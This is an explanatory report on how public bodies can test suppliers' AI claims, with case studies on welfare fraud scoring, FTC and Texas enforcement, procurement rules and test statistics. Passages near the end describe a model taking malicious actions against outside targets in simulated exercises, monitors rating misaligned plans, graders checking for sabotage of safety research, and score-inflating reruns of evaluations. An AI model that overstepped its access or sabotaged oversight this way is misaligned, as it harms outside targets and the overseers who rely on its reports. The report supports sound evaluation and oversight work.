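# How governments can vet outside organizations' claims about AI safety and transparency

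## What outside organizations offer governments, and why their claims are hard to check

Governments get much of their artificial intelligence, and increasingly the means of checking it, from outside organizations. These include technology companies, large consultancies, startups, universities and nonprofits. Vetting their claims means finding out whether what they say about safety, fairness or transparency is true, both before a public body relies on a system and throughout its use.

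Suppose an agency that pays welfare benefits wants to find applications that contain errors. A company offers an AI system, which it describes as safe, accurate and unbiased, that scores every application and flags the riskiest for investigation. A nonprofit offers a free audit framework, a set of criteria and procedures with which the agency can supposedly establish that the system deserves trust. A startup offers a "glass box" monitoring tool that, according to the startup, shows caseworkers why the system flagged a person and warns managers when something goes wrong. All three are suppliers, meaning any outside organization that makes such an offer, whether commercial or nonprofit, paid or free.

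### Three kinds of offer

The claims about the screening system's behavior cover how often it flags the wrong people and which groups its mistakes affect. Evidence for these claims has to come from the deployed system, meaning the exact model version, settings, data and human procedure that the agency uses. A test of an earlier version on another country's applicants is weak evidence at best. The consultancy Accenture built a fraud-detection algorithm for the city of Rotterdam, and journalists later found that it discriminated (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* cites city officials as saying that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

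With the audit framework, the nonprofit is making a claim about a method. The method is good if people who apply it find the faults that matter, and if two competent people applying it to the same system reach roughly the same finding. A completed framework does not show that the screening system works, and may show only that the agency has named a responsible manager and kept its records in order. Some such methods may even be harmful. The World Privacy Forum, a research nonprofit, reviewed a set of AI governance tools and found that about 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could lead to harm. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls this concerning.

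The startup's tool raises a different problem, because "glass box" has no fixed technical meaning. It can mean an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly, such as a short scoring table. It can also mean a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The agency then has to worry about faithfulness, which is how accurately the account reports what drove the output. Sometimes the term is a brand name. The National AI Centre's *Glass Box AI*, an entry in an Australian government directory of AI firms, describes a software company of that name whose platform and methods "align with" an international standard for managing AI. A claim of alignment is much weaker than a certificate of meeting the standard, and the entry mentions no certificate.

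Even when an organization's claim of transparency is honest, its other claims still need checking. Amsterdam built its own benefits screening system, Smart Check, around an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor so that people can see how a score was calculated. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the algorithm made it "transparent and explainable" which data had led to a flag. That seems to have been largely true, since reporters could use the versions the city disclosed to construct a hypothetical applicant and see how the model would score that person. The system still failed its live trial, for reasons that had little to do with a lack of transparency.

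### Who does the checking

This work is collectively called assurance, which the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. An evaluation tests what a system does, such as how often it makes errors on a set of cases. An audit checks a system or an organization against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. The criteria matter because, in the government's words, "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

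The assessor, the person or organization that checks a claim, can be the supplier, the buyer or a third party. A supplier that checks its own product often issues an attestation, a signed statement that something is true, with or without evidence attached. A buyer can run its own check, for instance by trying the screening system on past applications whose outcomes it already knows. A third party can also issue a certification, a written confirmation that a product, process or person meets a standard. In accreditation, a higher-level body formally recognizes that an assessor is competent and impartial, so a supplier that calls its product "accredited" has probably confused accreditation with certification.

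The supplier has the best access to the system but also the strongest reason to report good news. The agency knows its own applicants and procedures but often cannot look inside the model. A third party may be independent, but others decide what it sees and when. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam consulted the firm Deloitte, under a €35,000 contract, along with the city's data protection officer and Personal Data Commission, and that all three approved the project. They did so while the city was still building the system, so their approvals could not show how it would behave on live applications.

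There is no shortage of organizations offering to help. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), ministers put the British assurance market at more than 524 companies, with a gross value added (roughly, the firms' contribution to the economy) of £1.01 billion in 2024. They say it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. DSIT's earlier breakdown of the 524 is instructive:

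| Type of firm supplying AI assurance in the UK | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several | 182 |
| Specialized assurance companies | 84 |
| Organizations that adopt AI and do assurance in-house | 33 |

The largest group consists of companies that develop AI themselves. The count leaves out nonprofits and universities, so it would not include the nonprofit in the example. The figures are also rough. The same roadmap elsewhere gives the number of "UK-based assurance firms" as 161, and DSIT's forecast for 2035 had been £6.53 billion ten months earlier, although on different assumptions. The figures are still good enough to indicate how many offers a public body may receive, particularly alongside the 5,862 AI companies that the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted, up from 3,713 a year earlier.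 The UK government describes the quality of assurance goods and services as "currently unclear", a problem that the consortium described in techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* is now considering.

### Why the claims are hard to check

Suppliers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. To examine the screening system thoroughly, an assessor might want the training data, the model's parameters, the record of updates and repairs, and the documents that set out who oversees it. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often struggle to get such material. Some companies want to protect trade secrets or put delivery first, some do not recognize the risks their systems pose, and others do not know what an assessor needs and fear handing over too much. Some assessors therefore get full access to a system's inner workings while others get only documents,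 so two audits with the same name can rest on very different evidence.

Many agencies could not make much use of full access if they had it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in depth and interviewed officials at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five said that limited access to specialists such as data scientists was a difficulty. One of the purchases comes close to the imaginary case. The Department of Veterans Affairs was buying a system to help assess benefits claims, and its officials said they had struggled to set effective criteria for choosing between suppliers because they lacked technical expertise.

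The British government also has trouble hiring and keeping skilled staff. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reports that 70% of government bodies answering a survey saw difficulty in recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills as a barrier, and that around half of the digital and data roles advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Pay below private-sector levels is part of the reason. *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* (Markson, 2025) reports that the government spends about £14 billion a year with technology suppliers, but only 15 of the 6,000 people in its commercial network manage those suppliers full time.

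Even with more staff, an agency would still face the problem that a system's behavior depends on where it is used. For example, a screening system might correctly handle 80% of faulty applications and 80% of sound ones. In a test set of 1,000 applications, half of them faulty, it would flag 400 faulty applications and 100 sound ones, so four in five flags would be right. If only 70 in 1,000 applications were faulty, it would flag 56 faulty applications and 186 sound ones, so fewer than one in four flags would be right. The supplier's 80% figure would be accurate in both settings, but in the second, most of the people under investigation would have done nothing wrong.

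Vetting that relied only on tests before live use would have approved Amsterdam's Smart Check model, for example, which then performed poorly in a live pilot. More than half the cases in its training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. In its first tests, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's data scientists reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. Dutch nationals were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags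 to a threshold set too low, which the city could have corrected, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city ended the pilot that November.

AI systems also change after purchase. Suppliers issue new versions, and even an unchanged model can become less reliable as the people and circumstances it deals with change, which specialists call model drift. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Agencies can also acquire AI without deciding to buy it. GSA acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that met no stated requirement. An agency that vets only what it sets out to buy would miss such additions.

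Finally, the key words have no agreed meaning. "What does 'safe' actually mean?" asked a developer of autonomous vehicles whom researchers interviewed for DSIT. "Fair" is worse, since it has several exact definitions that contradict one another. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of Smart Check show how:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
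| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of those flagged who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The same decisions by the model were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the measure in the top row and worse for Dutch applicants on the other, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Amsterdam chose the top measure to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly, which is a defensible choice but a political rather than a technical one. When the underlying rate of faulty applications differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. An agency therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that a system "passed a fairness test" until it knows which test was used.

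### Why governments need outside help anyway

Few public bodies could build and check everything themselves. Nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry, according to Stanford University figures that GAO cites, and an agency that cannot fill its data posts cannot replace them. Building in-house doesn't guarantee success either, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, despite a committed team, unusual openness and an estimated €500,000 in spending on top of the Deloitte contract.

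An agency is also not a neutral judge of its own projects. Officials who have worked on a system for years want it to succeed, and they can miss problems they never thought to look for. In Amsterdam, outside journalists found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups, which included only 35 people, said they would not trust assurance that came solely from a profit-seeking developer. These are reasons to use outside assessors, provided that someone also checks the assessors' work.

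Refusing every offer also has drawbacks. Amsterdam's own comparison showed that its caseworkers were biased, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. It makes sense to compare a new system with the process it would replace, including that process's faults.

The agency with three offers needs to answer four questions. What exactly does each supplier claim, given that nobody can test "safe" or "glass box" without a more specific definition? Is the claim true of the deployed system, or only of a demonstration or last year's version? Who says the claim is true, and what do they gain from a favorable finding? If the claim proves false, can the agency stop paying, demand a repair, or put things right for the people it wrongly investigated? Existing contracts may not help much with the last question. *How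 State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyzed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

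## Turning a promise into a claim that can be tested

Suppose the company that offers the benefits agency its screening system writes in a brochure, "Our AI flags risky applications safely and without bias, and it is fully transparent." No test could prove that sentence wrong. If a third of the people flagged had done nothing wrong, the company could answer that two correct flags in three is safe by industry standards, and the agency would have no reply. A claim becomes testable once both sides agree in advance which result would count against it. Rewriting the claim this way is tedious, and the agency has to do part of the work, since the company can't know what the agency would regard as a failure.

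### Rewriting the brochure

To turn "safe" into a claim it can test, the agency first has to name the harm it is worried about. With a screening system, the most obvious harm is that an investigator goes through the finances of someone whose application was sound. One measure of this is the share of sound applications that the system flags. The agency then has to define "sound", for instance to mean that a full investigation finds no error that would change the payment.

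Next, the claim has to specify what is being tested. Besides the version number, it should give the cut-off score above which the screening model flags an application, because the same model flags more people when the cut-off is lower. It should also state how the flags are used, because a wrong flag does less damage if a caseworker reads the file before anything happens than if the system suspends payments automatically. The population should be the agency's own applicants over a stated period, including those who are hard to test, such as people who apply on paper.

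The threshold is the worst result that the agency will accept. The agency can't determine it from data, but can calculate what a given threshold would mean in practice. If 70 of every 1,000 applications are faulty, 930 are sound. A 5% limit on wrongly flagging sound applications would allow about 47 errors per 1,000 applications, or 1,860 a year at an agency that receives 40,000. Because a system that never flagged anybody would also meet this limit, the claim must also include how many of the faulty applications the system finds.

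Whether 5% is good depends on how well caseworkers do without the system. For a fair comparison, the caseworkers and the system should flag the same number of applications, since whoever flags fewer will usually flag fewer wrongly. Finally, the agency can test only a sample, and the rate in a sample may be low by luck. If the claim is stated at 95% confidence, a system whose true rate is over the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The number of cases needed depends on the claimed rate and is large for very low rates.

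The same seven entries can be used for the other words in the brochure. The figures below are invented, and a real agency would have to debate what they should be.

| Part of the claim | "Safe" | "Unbiased" | "Fully transparent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.2, cut-off 0.70 | Model 4.2, cut-off 0.70 | Model 4.2 with explanation tool 1.3 |
| Use | Choosing applications for a caseworker to review | Choosing applications for a caseworker to review | Telling the caseworker why the system flagged someone |
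| Population | All new housing benefit applications, January to June | The same applications, split by sex and nationality | All flagged applications in the same months |
| Measure | Share of sound applications flagged | Gap between groups in that share | Share of flags that disappear when the three factors listed as reasons are reset to typical values |
| Threshold | At most 5%, while finding at least half of the faulty applications | At most 2 percentage points | At least 90% |
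| Comparison | Caseworkers choosing the same number of applications | The gap in the caseworkers' own choices | Three other factors picked at random |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% for each pair of groups | 95% |

To test a claim that a system is "unbiased", the agency has to choose among measures of bias that can give opposite results, as they did for Amsterdam's Smart Check. It also has to list the groups to compare. Caseworkers and claimants' organizations can identify at-risk groups that the agency would otherwise miss, as Amsterdam missed applicants with children. A gap of exactly zero between groups is a poor threshold, because two samples almost never give identical rates, even when a system treats both groups alike.

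The word "fully" should be cut from "fully transparent", and "transparent" only means something once the claim specifies who can see what. The table's version is written for a caseworker who wants the reasons for a flag, and it includes one rough test of whether those reasons are faithful. An auditor might instead want the code and the training data, in which case the claim would list what the supplier will open, to whom and when.

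A supplier may reasonably hesitate to promise results for applicants its system has never scored. It can instead make a narrower claim, for example that version 4.2 wrongly flagged 4% of sound applications in another city in 2025. The agency then knows that it still has to find out how the system performs on its own applicants.

### What has to lie behind the claim

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write safety cases, documents in which they argue that a particular installation is acceptably safe for a particular use. A common layout separates claim, argument and evidence. The claim is the statement that the reader should accept. The evidence consists of test results, records and other facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, including any assumptions. Engineers usually split the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each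 one.

Sales material tends to leave out the argument. A brochure gives a percentage and perhaps mentions a test, and readers assume the result will apply to their own case. Writing the argument down makes that assumption explicit.

Suppose the screening company accepts the "safe" column of the table as its claim, and offers as evidence a report in which the model wrongly flagged 4% of the sound applications among 20,000 past cases. The argument from the report to the claim needs at least these steps:

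| Step in the argument | Evidence the agency needs | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the model that the agency will run | Version records and settings for both | The company may update the model later |
| The past applications resemble the new ones | A comparison by type, district and share of faulty applications | Rules and applicants change |
| The test correctly identified which applications were sound | Full investigations of a random sample, whatever their scores | Investigators miss some errors and disagree about others |
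| The low rate was not luck | The raw counts, overall and for each group | Small groups leave wide uncertainty |
| Caseworkers use the flags as intended | A live trial | Habits may change after the trial |

The third step is probably the hardest. Agencies mostly investigate applications that already look suspicious, so they know little about the rest. If the company counted every uninvestigated application as sound, it would mislabel an unknown number of faulty ones in its test. Investigating some applications at random would fix this, but it means bothering people who have given no cause for suspicion. The investigators should also not know which applications the system flagged, because they might look harder at those and find more faults.

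A reviewer can ask, at each step of such an argument, how the evidence could be true and the claim still false. Someone other than the supplier should do this, because the supplier has little incentive to, and a well-organized argument can still rest on a weak test.

### Claims that authorities have examined

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sells a tool for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the company made a claim that was quite specific by industry standards, saying the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4. In April 2025 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, compared with the 50% that random guessing would score on an even mix of human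 and AI texts.

Workado had advertised a tool trained on material including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the complaint alleged that the company had used only academic abstracts and text generated by ChatGPT. The tool may have done well on academic writing, but Workado had no support for extending that claim to "all types of text". A buyer who asked which texts the company had tested, and how many of each kind, would have had a good chance of finding the problem. The FTC's final order, dated August 28, 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, requires Workado to stop advertising the tool's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence for the figure.

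IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, claimed that its software performed with "zero gender or racial bias" and had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had evidence for neither claim. No finite number of tests can establish "zero bias", although one reliably measured gap is enough to refute it. The accuracy claim depends on which competitors and which test the company has in mind. An outside benchmark was available because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, tests face recognition software from many companies. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's results undermined the company's claims.

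IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC's complaint alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people, and that it lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) reports that the final order came in January 2025 and runs for 20 years. The order bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Like Workado, IntelliVision settled, so neither company had to defend its figures in a hearing and no judge ruled on the FTC's allegations.

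The Texas case is less clear-cut. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised low rates of hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements in the output. Its "critical hallucination rate" was supposedly less than 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" less than 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. The Texas Attorney General investigated and, in September 2024, announced a settlement and a finding that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were already sending patient data to the product in real time.

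In the settlement, Pieces denied that it broke the state's consumer protection law, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and strongly believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement does not establish the true hallucination rate.

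Even if the rate was right, the advertised phrase didn't specify whether it was per summary or per sentence, or what counted as "severe", and a hospital would need to know both. The company had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate was per summary, they would contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations in total. If it was per sentence, and each summary had 20 sentences, they could contain over 1,000. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined, and a strict definition can make almost any product look good.

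The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Pieces to clearly disclose the definitions of the metrics in its advertising, as the law firm Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate the metrics, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the Attorney General can end it after one.

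These cases show that enforcement is a poor substitute for vetting. Texas acted after hospitals had started using the product, and the FTC's orders restrict the two companies' future claims, which does little for customers who had already relied on the old figures. The cases don't show how common false claims are, because authorities pick companies that look suspicious.

### What governments now ask suppliers to hand over

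Some governments have started to ask for information before they buy AI systems. In the United States, the main federal rules on language models are in memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. OMB director Russell Vought's memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It carries out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI", exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

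Whenever an agency invites offers for a language model, it must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and benchmark scores
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

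If the agency thinks its planned use calls for more information, it can ask about training, content filters and the standing instructions that guide the model's answers. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics, and for benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy. A reseller may have to disclose any controls it has added. The memorandum advises agencies, where practical, not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also tells them to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, which helps an agency end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

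These disclosures only partly cover the template's seven entries. A model card can identify the version and report some measures, but it will rarely cover the agency's own population, and the memorandum sets no pass mark for truthfulness or neutrality. The memorandum would help the benefits agency even less, because the agency's screening system is a scoring model, not a language model, and agencies are left to decide whether the requirements apply to other kinds of AI.

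The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new "certifications" for companies that want to do business with the state. Despite the name, these are attestations, in which a company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models with harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest", and the departments were only to recommend certifications that the state "may" use.

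Both governments want unbiased AI, but they mean different things by it. OMB is concerned with political slant, while California lists harmful bias alongside unlawful discrimination and surveillance. A vendor could honestly satisfy one without having tested for the other. The two sets of rules may even conflict. M-26-04 lets agencies request additional information about any changes a vendor made to comply with non-federal regulations, which would seem to include California's.

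The 120 days ran out on July 28. In May, officials still expected to deliver the recommendations by the end of July, according to the California Department of General Services' *Meeting Recap* (2026). California does not appear to have adopted the attestations by mid-September, since the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), from September 18, cites the March order but mentions no resulting certification. The state already required bidders to disclose generative AI in what they offer, and required the agency's chief information officer to then assess the risk, according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025).

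The laws California did adopt rely on outsiders. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September, Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. The laws will take time to have any effect, because the September order gives the state until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for the independent organizations.

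### How much paperwork is enough

Merve Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticizes M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. The memorandum's text largely supports these criticisms. The bias evaluations that agencies may request are the vendor's own, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to repeat them. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before using an option to extend one. California's planned attestations have another weakness. They cover policies and safeguards, so a company could truthfully describe an excellent anti-bias policy while selling a biased model. An opinion piece in Industry Insider, a publication about government technology, supports the intent but similarly warns that a certification alone can't guarantee the result.

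One argument for light paperwork is cost. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade group for contractors, reports in *Friday Flash 7 17 2026* (2026) that the US Department of War suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program for contractors in July 2026, out of concern that the expense could drive innovative companies out of defense work. That concern is weaker evidence than a count of firms that left, but it is plausible for AI as well, since a large developer can spread the cost of a compliance department over many contracts and a startup cannot. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reports that contractors also pressed GSA for changes to its draft rule on language models, even after it had improved. GSA issued the resulting contract clause around the end of September, and Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*,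 found both relief and continuing worry among people who had commented on it.

There are practical reasons too. A reseller often can't provide what the original developer won't share, and M-26-04 tells agencies to take this into account. An agency without data scientists gains little from a thousand pages of technical documents. A supplier's statement has some value even if nobody checks it at the time, because it puts the company on record. The FTC could compare Workado's 98% claim with a test result only because Workado had published the number.

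Hickok objects to suppliers marking their own work, and a longer form would not fix that, so the paperwork can probably stay short without losing much. The benefits agency could ask the screening company for a single page with the seven entries and the raw counts behind each rate, and for the right to run the system on applications the agency chooses. A small firm with an honest test could produce the page in a few days, whereas one that had never run a test would struggle. The agency should then check more thoroughly when a mistake would do people more harm. A model card may be enough for the chatbot that a vendor added to GSA's building maintenance software, but somebody other than the supplier should repeat the test for a system that decides whose finances an investigator examines.

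## Testing safety and accuracy claims independently

Once the screening company has stated its claim on a single page and agreed to a test, the benefits agency can run the system on its own applications. The agency might do this itself or hire a specialist firm, which Singapore has piloted. Either way, it needs a test that a bad system would probably fail, and most of the work comes before anyone runs the model.

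### Running the test

The agency should write down the claim, the pass mark and the number of attempts before anybody sees a result. Otherwise, people who want the project to go ahead will argue that a result of 6% is close enough to a pass mark of 5%. Each retest also gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If a bad system passes one time in twenty, a supplier that can try five times with fresh samples has a 23% chance of getting it through. A Fortune (2026) story about revised scores for OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra describes rerunning evaluations under different conditions to maximize scores as a known industry practice.

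The agency should then draw applications at random from its own recent work, because those it happens to have in a convenient format may be unusual. However, a random sample of 1,000 may include only about 70 faulty applications. If the system finds about half of those, the agency will know the system's detection rate only to within about 12 percentage points either way. The agency can add faulty applications from old files, but it should report those results separately, because past investigators found those faults and the system may be better at finding the kinds that people already know how to find.

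The supplier should not see the test cases beforehand, since even an honest company will be tempted to adjust its model to them. If the system runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier will see the cases as soon as the test starts. The agency can still keep the correct answers to itself and hold back a second set of cases for the next test.

Someone also has to confirm that the system tested is the one caseworkers will use. Published results often come from a slightly different system. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but notes that its results reflect a special form of access and "not the default production configuration". The safety lab Apollo Research tested a "near-final" version of Astra. Anyone who tests a model before its release has to work with an unfinished one, but a buyer needs to know about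 the difference.

Small differences in settings can greatly change a model's test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled it out, the model did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). For a language model, the version entry in the claim should therefore also list the instructions and the connected tools.

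Test results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. When the screening company issues version 4.3, the agency can run the same applications through the old and new versions and examine the decisions that changed, which is much less work than starting again.

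Scoring is fairly simple for the screening system, because full investigations have already established which applications in the sample are sound. Chatbot answers and written summaries are harder to score because somebody has to judge each one. Testers often give this job to another language model, whose verdicts need checking. AISI used such a grader to look for signs that four models had sabotaged safety research they were supposed to help with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff read a subset of the transcripts the grader had flagged and found that every flag in that subset was false. Reading a sample of what the grader passed is just as important. Two people should score that sample separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts, so that the agency also learns how often people disagree.

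Finally, the assessor should report raw counts, the range of true rates that are consistent with those counts, and any cases left out because the system crashed or refused to answer. Few testers do all of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are published sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune that OpenAI's description of one hallucination test for Astra "doesn't even include the number of test items".

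### How many cases are enough

The screening company has promised to flag at most 5% of sound applications. If the agency tests the system on 1,000 sound applications, a system whose true rate is exactly 5% would flag 50 on average, but might flag 40 or 60 by chance. The agency has to set the limit at 38 flags to keep such a system from passing more than one time in twenty. With that limit, even a better system, with a true rate of 4%, would fail more than half the time. With 5,000 sound applications, the limit would be 224 flags and the 4% system would pass about 96% of the time, so a supplier that believes in its product should want a large test.

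Rare failures call for a different calculation, because a test may not find any. Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 500 test conversations. Its failure rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one case goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

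(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

| Independent cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
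| 500 | 0.6% | 0.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 0.0016% |

The 500 clean conversations are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or six dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, which Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations, a tester would need about 300,000 clean cases. An expert who took ten minutes to read each one would need 50,000 hours. Testers would probably have to use automated graders to check claims like this, and a grader that makes one mistake in 1,000 cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000.

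The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Fifty conversations reworded ten times each provide much less evidence than 500 separate ones. If the grader notices only half the failures, the upper bound doubles.

The Astra system card gives a real example. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and used a monitoring model to rate any misbehavior from 0 to 4. The monitor gave no 4s, the rating for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, such actions should occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind. That result is useful, but it depends on the monitor recognizing these actions, and tasks from one company's staff are not fully independent. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability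 across settings. The test is better suited to comparing models. On the same tasks, Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73, a difference that is unlikely to be due to luck.

### Why most alarms can be false

The startup that offers the agency a monitoring tool might claim that the tool catches 95% of a chatbot's unsafe outputs and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones. Even if both figures are accurate, nearly every alarm could be false if very few outputs are unsafe, just as most of the screening system's flags were wrong when few applications were faulty.

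Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe and 99,900 are safe. The tool catches 95 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the safe ones, so it raises 5,090 alarms and only 95 of them, or 1.9%, are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate (the share of outputs that are unsafe), *c* is the share of unsafe outputs that the tool catches and *f* is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. When *b* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*. For half the alarms to be right in this example, the tool could wrongly flag only about 1 safe output in 1,000. Catching 100% of unsafe outputs instead of 95% would barely change the result.

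The tool may still be useful. It cuts the number of outputs to read from 100,000 to 5,090 and misses only five unsafe ones, so an agency that could never read everything might be able to read the flagged ones. But at ten minutes per alarm, the review would take about 850 hours of staff time, and people who find nothing wrong 98 times in 100 tend to stop looking carefully. The agency should ask for the expected number of alarms per week at its own volume and base rate. If it doesn't know the base rate, it can have people read a random sample of outputs to estimate it.

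### New York's subway scanners

New York City ran its 2024 pilot of AI-powered weapon scanners without much of this preparation. The police tested scanners made by Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They later reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

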